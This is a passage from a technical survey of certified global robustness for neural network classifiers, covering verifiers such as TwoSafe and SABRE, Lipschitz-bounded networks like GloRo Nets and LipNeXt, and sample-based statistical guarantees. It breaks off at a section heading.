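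The small network at ε = 0.1 shows how much precision the method recovers. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two runs in the first and second inputs.

1. The first hidden unit is always on, so its output differs by d₁ + d₂.
2. The second is unstable in both runs. Its input differs by d₁ − d₂, which is at most 0.2 in size, so its output differs by (d₁ − d₂)/2, give or take 0.1.
3. Logit A therefore differs by 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, give or take 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

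Subtracting the two runs' zonotopes gives a bound of 0.7 instead, because each run adds its own error of 0.25 at the unstable unit. The gap between this bound and the tracked one widens as the radius ε shrinks. At ε = 0.001, subtraction still gives 0.502, while the tracked bound is 0.003 and the true maximum is 0.002.

### From a difference to a proof

TwoSafe turns these bounds into a proof by solving a linear program for each ordered pair of classes j and k. For the asymmetric property, the constraints require class j to lead every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in one run and class k to win in the other, with the difference between the runs staying within the tracked bound. For the symmetric property, class k must also lead by at least that amount. If none of the programs has a solution, the property holds.

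In the small network with τ = 0.6, the required lead is 0.405. A change of at most 0.3 cannot remove it, so the asymmetric property holds at ε = 0.1. The bound of 0.7 from subtraction is too loose to prove this.

With more than two classes, an input can have the required lead at a confidence well below τ, such as 0.23 in a six-class network. TwoSafe therefore proves more than the property requires, so it can fail to prove a true property. However, the condition is much simpler than the 35-segment softmax approximation that Athavale and colleagues used in 2024, and Teuber and colleagues proved that it is also more precise.

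Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. When the top classes are nearly tied, even a tiny difference between the networks can change which class wins, so a tight bound on that difference does not prove that they agree. If the proof only has to cover inputs where one network's top class has a clear lead, a small difference cannot change the winner. The confidence threshold in global robustness requires the same kind of lead, which is another reason it matters.

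### Splitting generators

If a linear program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs. If they violate the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem and tries again on each part. Splitting [0, 1] at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss pairs that straddle the split, such as 0.48 and 0.52.

TwoSafe splits the range of a generator's multiplier instead. The inputs run from 0 to 0.55 when p is between −1 and 0, and from 0.45 to 1 when p is between 0 and 1. The two parts overlap by ε, and both contain the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Every allowed pair stays in at least one half, because each pair corresponds to some choice of p, a and b, and the split only halves the range of one of these numbers. The tool can also split a or b, which narrows the difference between the runs. It uses a heuristic to estimate which generator has the most influence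 on the output, and splits that one.

### TwoSafe's results

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a two-hour limit and 32 gigabytes of memory. The smallest is the bar exam network from their 2024 tests, with seven hidden units. The others are the HAR network, with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs, an ACAS Xu network, and a network that classifies particles for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC network has 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs and five classes. The times below are for completed proofs unless noted otherwise.

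| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s |
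| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7 s |

The 2024 verifier proved the properties of the bar exam network about as quickly as TwoSafe, but it proved nothing about the three larger networks. It ran out of memory in every HAR test and timed out in every asymmetric ACAS Xu test. On the LHC network, it timed out at τ = 0.99 and returned spurious counterexamples at lower thresholds.

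The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, so the 1.4-second HAR proof at τ = 0.6 establishes both at that threshold and every higher one. For the same reason, the symmetric violation at ε = 0.01 shows that the asymmetric property is false in the case where TwoSafe ran out of memory.

The HAR network was much easier to verify than the ACAS Xu network, although it has more inputs and more ReLUs. TwoSafe needed no splits for its HAR proofs, but needed between 2,838 and 168,798 for the symmetric proofs on ACAS Xu. The HAR network was trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero and tends to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu network also has six hidden layers, so approximation errors can accumulate over more layers.

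### Branching on differences

Branch and bound can also split on the differences themselves. Fukuda and colleagues do this in SABRE, a tool that verifies output stability. SABRE builds on RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024 to study single perturbations that fool a network on many inputs.

RaVeN encloses the change in a ReLU's output with the same two straight lines as Wang, Huang and Zhu. It also uses information about each run. For instance, if a unit is off in both runs, its output difference is 0 whatever the input difference. When the range of the input difference is symmetric about 0, the zonotope method uses the same two lines for a unit that is unstable in both runs. RaVeN does not split, so its result is inconclusive if its bounds are too loose.

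SABRE then chooses a unit and splits the problem into two cases, according to whether the unit's input is at least or at most as large in the first run as in the second. In the small network, one split on the second hidden unit makes the bound exact. If d₁ − d₂ is at least 0, the unit's output rises by at most d₁ − d₂, so logit A changes by at most 2d₁, or 0.2. If d₁ − d₂ is at most 0, the unit's output cannot rise, and logit A rises by at most d₁ + d₂, again 0.2. The same reasoning limits any fall to 0.2.

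Ordinary branch and bound would split on whether the unit is on or off in one of the runs. That split reduces only one end of the range, from −0.3 to 0.3 down to −0.3 to 0.2. In a similar example by Fukuda and colleagues, an ordinary split leaves a range of −0.15 to 0.15, and a split on the difference leaves −0.067 to 0.15.

The signs of the differences do not determine whether each unit is on or off, so some approximation error can remain after every possible split on differences. SABRE is therefore incomplete, whereas ordinary splitting would eventually make every unit linear.

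Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 verification problems. The networks included one fully connected and one convolutional network for MNIST, and one network for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. SABRE first runs RaVeN and branches only if RaVeN fails. They also built two versions of SABRE that branch on individual units, as earlier tools do.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ordinary splitting (two versions) |
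|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12, 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23, 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6, 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28, 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24, 23 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems, and branching on differences solved another 204. The other 498, or 61%, remained unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. The choice of unit to split made a large difference. To choose, SABRE uses the dual of its linear program to estimate how much splitting each candidate would tighten the output bound. When units were chosen at random, branching added only 8 CIFAR-10 problems and 9 GTSRB problems.

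On CIFAR-10, ordinary splitting did better overall, but the result depended on the radius. At ε = 1/256, the two ordinary versions each added 16 problems and SABRE added 5. At 2/256, the ordinary versions added 8 and 11, and SABRE added 10. At 3/256, the ordinary versions each added 4 and SABRE added 8.

Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on a difference gains little when its range is already narrow. The CIFAR-10 network also has more unstable units than the other image networks, so each split improves only a small part of the bound. Switching between the two kinds of split might work better than using either alone, but they leave this for future work because it would need a rule for when to switch.

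### What "global" covered

Researchers choose the domain on which a global property must hold, and published tests use very different ones.

| Test | Domain | Radius (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoSafe, HAR | the full normalised box [−1, 1]⁵⁶¹ | 0.001 and 0.01 |
| TwoSafe, LHC | [−0.5, 0.5]¹⁶ | 0.001 |
| TwoSafe, ACAS Xu | a small part of the input box | 0.001 |
| SABRE, ACAS Xu | input ranges from the original benchmark | 0.1 |
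| SABRE, image networks | a ball of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around one image | 1/256 to 3/256 |
| Wang, Huang and Zhu, cruise control | images between a lower and an upper limit for each pixel | 2/255 |

SABRE's image results are closer to local robustness than to a guarantee on every input. Each proof covers only pairs of images that both lie within 12/256 of a chosen image. Unlike an ordinary local proof, it limits how abruptly the output can change anywhere near that image. But the ball of images it covers fills at most one part in 10⁸⁰⁶ of the MNIST box, and covering the whole box with overlapping balls of this size would take more than 10⁸¹⁶ proofs.

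Small domains also make verification easier. Fukuda and colleagues counted unstable units in both copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total and found only 406 on average, even when every pixel could vary. SABRE's largest network has 9,518 neurons, and the largest that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen verified has 2,077. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's result covers the whole image box, so these sizes do not show which method scales better.

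TwoSafe's ACAS Xu domain includes every combination of the two angles, but only a twentieth of each aircraft's speed range. These speed restrictions alone limit the domain to 0.25% of the full input box, and the distance between the aircraft is restricted as well. The domain covers encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and slow and the network's own aircraft is near its top speed. The guarantee does not cover more dangerous encounters at close range.

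The ACAS Xu guarantee may also be vacuous. TwoSafe looks for confident inputs only at the centres of the zonotopes it analyses, and Athavale and colleagues report that it found none for ACAS Xu, even though the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 alone involved more than 300,000 zonotopes. A likely reason is that ACAS Xu networks learn to reproduce a table of costs and were not designed to feed a softmax. A softmax over five nearly equal scores gives a confidence of about 0.2, far below every threshold tested.

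Teuber and colleagues suggest measuring domains like the LHC one in standard deviations. If the LHC features use that scale, the box includes only values within half a standard deviation of zero. That range covers 38% of the values of a normally distributed feature, and far fewer particles would have all 16 features in the box.

The HAR domain is the full box, so it contains every sample in the dataset. It also contains many inputs that no phone could produce, because the 561 features are statistics of the same few motion signals and cannot vary independently. For the same reason, changing every feature by up to 0.01 differs from adding a small error to the phone's sensor readings, which could change some features by more than 0.01.

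Athavale and colleagues do not report how much of the HAR box has a confidence above τ, only that TwoSafe found at least one confident input. The HAR proofs needed no splits, so the only centre to check in those runs was the middle of the box, where all features are 0.

The violation at ε = 0.01 is better evidence that the guarantee at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6 is not vacuous. Its two inputs are in different classes and both have confidence above 0.6, so the guarantee protects inputs in at least two classes. No such pair is known for τ = 0.99. Geometry also doesn't determine what share of the box is protected, since at such a small radius a network could be confident on almost all of it. Running the network on random points from the box would give a good estimate of that share.

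## Networks trained to be globally robust

Verifiers that analyse a trained network over its whole input domain have handled at most several thousand units. Designers can get guarantees for larger networks by training an architecture whose Lipschitz constant is easy to bound and letting the network abstain wherever the bound is too weak to certify its answer. The largest networks with such a guarantee now have two billion parameters.

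### The abstention logit

In 2021, Leino and colleagues built the abstention definition into a network's output layer. Their network, a GloRo Net, computes a logit yᵢ for each class i as usual, and stores an upper bound Kᵢ on that logit's Lipschitz constant. If j is the top class, the logit for abstaining is

y⊥ = the maximum, over all classes i ≠ j, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

When the input changes by at most ε, another class's logit can rise by at most Kᵢε and the top logit can fall by at most Kⱼε. The abstention logit adds both bounds to the other class's logit. If the top logit is still higher, no other class's logit can exceed it within ε, so the classifier is locally robust at that input. Otherwise ⊥ has the highest logit and the network abstains.

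Suppose a network with two classes gives logits of 3.0 and 1.2, and K is 1 for both. At ε = 0.5, the abstention logit is 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2. This is below 3.0, so the network predicts the first class. At ε = 1, the abstention logit is 3.2, which exceeds 3.0, so the network abstains. This prediction of the first class is certified at any radius below 0.9.

A network built this way for radius ε/2 satisfies the abstention definition at ε. If it predicted different classes at two inputs at most ε apart, both certificates would cover their midpoint, and the underlying classifier would have to predict both classes there, which is impossible.

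The bounds K come from the weights and hold for every input, so this argument doesn't require a cover of the input space. The network can check each input when it arrives and return ⊥ if the check fails, which the definition allows.

The only change to training is an extra class, ⊥, which is never the correct label. An ordinary loss function then penalises the network both for predicting the wrong class and for lacking the margin to certify the right one. To avoid abstaining, the network has to increase its margins relative to its steepest slope. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not help, because every K would grow by the same factor as the margins.

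Leino and colleagues compute each K as a product of layer norms, since the exact constant is NP-hard to find. They estimate the norms by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below. A few steps per update are enough during training, but the final calculation must run to convergence, or the certificates could be false. After that, each K is fixed, and certifying an input takes one run of the network. On one machine, a GloRo Net certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while an earlier method by Wong and colleagues took 42 minutes.

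### Is one constant enough?

According to the theorem of Leino and colleagues mentioned earlier, one global bound can certify any finite set of points that local bounds can, if the classifier may change. This holds even though most regions are flatter than the steepest one, which might make a single bound for the whole space seem wasteful.

Suppose local bounds certify a classifier at radius ε at every point of a finite set S. By the midpoint argument, points of S in different classes are more than 2ε apart. We can build a new classifier by dividing the space into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one point of S, and keeping only the walls between cells of different classes. The new classifier's score is the distance to the nearest remaining wall, positive for one class and negative for the other. This score changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so its global Lipschitz constant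 is 1. Every input on a wall is equally close to two nearest points of S from different classes, so if a point of S were within ε of a wall, it would be within 2ε of a point in the other class. Every score on S therefore has magnitude greater than ε, and the global constant certifies every point of S at radius ε.

The theorem does not show that a network of a given size can represent this function, that training will find it, or that it will do well on inputs outside S. Even if training found it, the product of layer norms might be well above 1 and so fail to certify it.

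Measurements on trained networks show some of this gap. For a CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of 15.8 on the global constant, and a search found slopes as steep as 11.0. They estimated that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise verified-robust accuracy from 58% to 64%, so a tight bound could add at most about six points. The steepest slopes found near individual test images averaged 3.7. This training had not produced the even slope of the theorem's construction, but it came far closer than ordinary training, which gives global bounds several orders of magnitude larger.

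GloRo Nets set records for verified-robust accuracy in 2021, reaching 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 and 58% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier deterministic method reached 48% on MNIST at the same radius.

### Layers that cannot stretch

Later networks avoid estimating K by using layers that are 1-Lipschitz by design, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. If this bound applies to the full logit vector in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 times the change in the input, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. For logits of 3.0 and 1.2, the radius is 1.27 instead of 0.9.

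Layers should also avoid shrinking distances, or the margins get smaller as the network gets deeper. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances because they only rotate or reflect their inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training.

The oldest method adds a penalty to the loss. For a weight matrix W, the penalty is the squared size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, and it is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Because training has to balance the penalty against accuracy, W usually ends up only close to orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is not exactly 1.

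Parameterisation removes this problem. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a formula converts θ into a suitable weight matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ), the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose, is orthogonal for every θ. In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and a and −a off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. However, training must evaluate the formula and differentiate through it for every layer at every step.

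Manifold optimisation starts with orthogonal matrices. It projects each gradient step onto the directions that preserve orthogonality, then multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation.

The activation function also matters. ReLU never increases distances, but it can reduce them to zero because it maps all negative numbers to zero. This is one reason the product of layer norms can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, as in the network that computes |x|. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which preserves length because it only sorts each pair of values. GloRo Nets also scored higher with MinMax than with ReLU.

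### LipNeXt and current scores

The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which uses manifold optimisation to train orthogonal matrices by rotating them at each step. Large networks need small training steps, so each rotation is close to the identity, and a few terms of a power series usually approximate it well. The method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data to stop small errors from accumulating.

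An image network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Attention, the usual method in large models, multiplies parts of the input by one another and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Convolutions have one, but Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

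The table compares LipNeXt with LiResNet (Hu et al., 2023) and BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Generated images" means that training also used images from a diffusion model. Certified accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
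| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
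| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at this radius has risen by 23 points since 2021. Much of the gain comes from data. Training on generated images improved BRONet by nearly eight points, more than the gap between any two designs in the table trained on the same kind of data. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained on generated images. Its certified accuracy is only half a point higher, though its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher.

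The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is small. It allows a change of 36 steps out of 255 in one colour value, or about two-thirds of a step in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Local verifiers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which allows changes about three times as large in ℓ2.

Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, its clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. Its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network. The trade-off also appears between designs. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the older AOL network has only 71.6% clean accuracy but certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, more than either LipNeXt in the table.

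Adding parameters can lower certified accuracy at larger radii. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images reversed them.

### A law linking smoothness to size

There is a theoretical reason to expect smooth networks to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d-dimensional inputs more closely than the noise should allow, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

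√(nd/p)

The law assumes that inputs have a length of about 1, that small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier. The main idea is easiest to follow when the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. Concentration makes its value nearly the same on almost all inputs, so it can't often be both near 1 and near −1. At least one of these two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
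2. Both labels occur many times among the n examples. The chance that this function fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

Fitting n examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough just to fit them. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, and the constant could be near 1 only with about 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is essentially the best possible, because a sum of n bumps, one centred on each example, fits the data smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters.

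Real images vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke propose replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. This gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters for MNIST. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about three million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, 5 to 50 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison of the theory with real data highly speculative.

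LipNeXt improves with size. On 400 ImageNet classes, making its layers four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with the law but barely tests it, because the law concerns models that fit their training data below the noise level. A network that fits less closely can be both small and smooth.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, but for arbitrary bounded data the lower bound falls to about √(n/p), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) treats an intermediate case in which extreme values are more common than under isoperimetry. The original rate still holds if the model's complexity (p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term) is at most 61n. Above that limit, the proven bound is weaker and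 is compatible with a constant near 1 at only about n√d parameters. With 784 dimensions, this means roughly 28 parameters per example instead of 784, ignoring constants and logarithms. Peter also shows that the weaker bound cannot be improved for some data distributions and very complex models.

None of these results implies that a large model will be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stay non-robust at every size.

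### Training against a verifier

Lipschitz networks limit changes measured by a norm, but some applications need other guarantees. Chen and colleagues train security classifiers to satisfy several global properties at once, including the high-confidence property that later inspired the asymmetric definition. Their other properties are:

- Monotonicity, which requires that raising a suspicious feature never lowers the score.
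- Stability, which limits how far an attacker can move the score by changing one cheap feature.
- Redundancy, which requires an attacker to change features in several groups to evade a confident detection.
- Small neighbourhood, a form of output stability that measures each feature's change in standard deviations.

Market prices partly determined the choice of features. On an underground forum, Twitter accounts with names of at most four characters sold for an average of $1,598, and those with longer names for $298. The properties therefore treat obtaining a short name as expensive and changing from one longer name to another as cheap.

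The classifiers are sums of if-then rules, not neural networks. For example, one rule in a detector of cryptocurrency-mining pages subtracts 1.99 from the score if a page does not use WebAssembly and runs at most one background worker. Such rules are easy to verify with an integer program, which gives every condition a 0-or-1 variable for each of two inputs and searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property.

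Training alternates between a booster, which adds a new group of rules to improve accuracy, and a fixer, which removes any violations. Suppose the verifier finds that a page with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical page with three, which violates monotonicity. The fixer adds a constraint that the rules triggered by the first page must not add up to more than those triggered by the second. This constraint covers every pair of pages that triggers the same rules. The fixer then retrains the classifier under all the constraints collected so far and calls the verifier again. If the constraints contradict one another, training stops and reports failure. Any classifier the procedure returns has passed the verifier on every property.

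A classifier with all five properties detected 81.6% of Twitter spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine ones, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for an ordinary tree-based classifier. For mining pages, four properties left the detection rate at 100% but raised false alarms from 0.3% to 3.2%. Ordinary training took one minute, while the median time for training with verification ranged from 25 minutes on the smallest dataset to three days on the largest. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks against attacks on the same properties, but further attacks produced violations in most of these networks.

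### Repairing a trained network

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *REGLO*, take a trained neural network and change only its last layer of weights. They require that any two inputs in a chosen region that differ by at most δ have outputs that differ by at most c. If a pair violates this, the slope must exceed c/δ somewhere between the two inputs, so they can search for single points with steep slopes instead of searching for pairs. A steep point does not always mean a violation, because the steep region may be very narrow.

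For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer program finds the steep linear regions one at a time. The interleaved two-copy encoding of Wang, Huang and Zhu then bounds how much the last hidden layer can change in each region, and a convex optimisation finds the smallest change to the final weights that meets the limit in all of these regions. Changing only the final weights does not move the borders of the linear regions, but it can make other regions too steep, so the procedure repeats until it finds no more steep regions.

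Fu and colleagues prove that this full procedure always finds a repair for a ReLU network, because setting all the final weights to zero gives a constant output, which satisfies any limit. The proof does not guarantee that a useful repair exists.

The experiments on two datasets used a less compute-intensive version, which searched for steep points by sampling and repaired only 30 areas. For a network that classifies credit applicants, the goal was that changing an applicant's age would change the output by at most 0.01. Repair reduced the verified bound on this change from 12.5 to 0.29, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. This is a large improvement, but the bound is still above 0.01, so it does not prove the property. An attack on the repaired network found a change of 0.028, almost three times the limit, even though the reported share of violating pairs is 0.0%.

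When the repair covered only applicants aged 25 to 54, accuracy fell to 69.3%. Labeling every applicant a good risk would be about as accurate, since about 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks. For traffic signs, the limit was 0.5. The repair lowered the verified bound for one class from 232 to 7.6, and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.4%. The bound is still above the limit, so the property remains unproved, but it may hold, because the largest change an attack found after the repair was 0.2.

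Fu and colleagues also compared REGLO with Chen and colleagues' method on the small-neighbourhood property. REGLO satisfied the property on all three security datasets, taking between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. On Fu and colleagues' machine, Chen and colleagues' method took more than two hours on two of the datasets and ran out of time after 24 hours on the third, Twitter spam accounts. On that dataset, REGLO's network had slightly higher overall accuracy than the unfinished classifier (93.1% against 92.2%) and detected more of the spam accounts (94.6% against 87.1%), but it wrongly flagged 9.2% of genuine accounts, four times the unfinished classifier's 2.3%.

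### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

A robust network can still be wrong, and it is hard to tell from published scores how often a certified answer is wrong. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of test images correctly, and 41.2% are both correctly classified and certified robust. If it abstained whenever it lacked a certificate, it would withhold correct answers on 15.8% of the images. It misclassifies 43.0%, and the scores do not include how many of these wrong predictions also have certificates. If all of them did, more than half of the answers the network gave would be wrong. Researchers could easily report the real share, which is probably much lower because wrong predictions tend to have small margins.

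The same scores are weak evidence of how the network behaves on inputs unlike the test images. ⊥ is never the correct label in training, so the network isn't taught to abstain on noise or on objects it has never encountered. It must still abstain on some inputs, because a network that certifies every answer at 36/255 keeps its classes more than 72/255 apart. If its classes divide into two equally common groups on uniform noise, it must abstain on at least 28% of that noise. It could still name a class for the remaining 72%, with a valid certificate for every answer.

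## Estimating global robustness from samples

Many networks are too large for whole-domain verifiers and were not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. For these networks, it may still be possible to give a statistical guarantee that, with 99.9% confidence, at most a fraction p of the inputs drawn from some distribution lack local robustness at radius ε. Unlike the plain definition, this guarantee can hold for a network that has a decision boundary. In the small two-input network, with inputs drawn uniformly from the square and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the true fraction is 28%, which is the share of the square within 0.1 of the boundary.

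### How many inputs to check

Let q be the true fraction of inputs that lack local robustness. To estimate it, draw n inputs independently, run a complete local verifier on each, and let q̂ be the fraction that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The proof is short.

1. Score each check 1 if the input fails and 0 if it passes. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to the exponential of s times the total score's excess over nq, for any s > 0, gives P(q̂ − q ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) · Mⁿ, where M is the mean of exp(s · (score − q)).
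2. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, M is at most exp(s²/8).
3. The bound is then exp(n(s²/8 − st)), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).
4. Underestimates have the same bound, hence the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives n = ln(2/α)/(2t²). For an error of t = 0.01 at 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001), n is 38,005. The formula does not depend on the number of input coordinates, so 38,005 checks are enough for both ACAS Xu and CIFAR-10.

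Fewer checks are needed if none fails. A network that fails on more than a fraction p of inputs passes n checks in a row with probability below (1 − p)ⁿ, so n only has to be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

| Error t, or limit p | Checks to estimate q within t | Checks to show q ≤ p if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,521 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 38,005 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 6,905 |
| 0.000001 | 3.8 trillion | 6.9 million |

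Verifiers sometimes time out, so *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses proofs to set a lower limit on the robust share and successful attacks to set an upper limit. The CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 competition had a robust share between 66.04% and 72.62% on 10,000 test images. Sampling error for that many images widens the range by 1.95 percentage points at each end. If the images are a fair sample, the share for all images from the same source is therefore between 64.1% and 74.6%, with 99.9% confidence.

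### What a small fraction can hide

Sampling does not require covering the box because its guarantee allows exceptions. The covering argument used two classifiers that differ only in a tiny spike around one point, which local queries can miss. The claim "at most 1% of inputs fail" is true of both, so a sampler does not need to find the spike.

The exceptions can still matter, because a service that receives a million inputs a day could have 10,000 vulnerable ones at p = 0.01. Samples also estimate the worst case poorly, as VHAGaR's much higher bounds on the minimal margin showed.

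The guarantee also depends on the distribution the inputs were sampled from. If no input becomes more than c times as likely when conditions change, the failing fraction grows at most c-fold. With c = 10, for example, a failure rate of 1% could rise to at most 10%. If the new conditions produce inputs that the old distribution never did, the old estimate does not cover them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a sampling verifier for compiled networks, therefore reports each verdict with the distribution it holds for.

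A proof at each sampled input covers an attacker who receives a random input and alters it by up to ε, but not one who also chooses the starting input, because that attacker can pick from the 1% of inputs that fail.

### Proofs at sampled inputs

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define global robustness as the largest safe radius, averaged over a test set. They measure distance as the number of changed pixels (the Hamming distance). Their tool tries each pixel alone, then every pair, then every triple, and runs the network on a grid of values for the chosen pixels. If no combination of a given size changes the class, the image is proven safe against that many changes, provided the grid is fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. For an upper bound on the radius, the tool applies the most damaging changes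 one after another until the class flips, then removes the unnecessary ones.

For an MNIST network with images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the average over 5,300 images was 2.1 pixels. Checking single pixels alone gave an estimate of 1.97 and took less than 0.1 seconds per image. Checking larger sets soon takes much more computation, since a full-size MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples.

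An average radius is harder to extend beyond the test set than a proportion. A radius here can be anywhere from 0 to 196 pixels, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the test-set average is within 5.2 pixels of the true average, at 99.9% confidence. For a proportion, such as the share of images that survive every single-pixel change, the error bound from the same sample is 2.7 percentage points.

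Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw both inputs from the distribution D:

P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here δ is the radius and ε is the tolerated failure rate. Mangal and colleagues intend this for settings without attackers, where only naturally occurring pairs matter. Their algorithm joins two copies of the network and works backwards from the violation to find a set of regions that contain every violating pair. This proves that pairs outside these regions are safe. Inside them, the algorithm estimates the violation rate by importance sampling, which draws more often from these regions and then reweights the results.

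The paper reports no experiments, and images would be a difficult case. The 10,000 MNIST test images form about 50 million pairs, and the closest pair is 0.33 apart in ℓ∞, so at a radius of 0.1 the definition would depend on pairs that almost never occur.

### Sampling inside the ball as well

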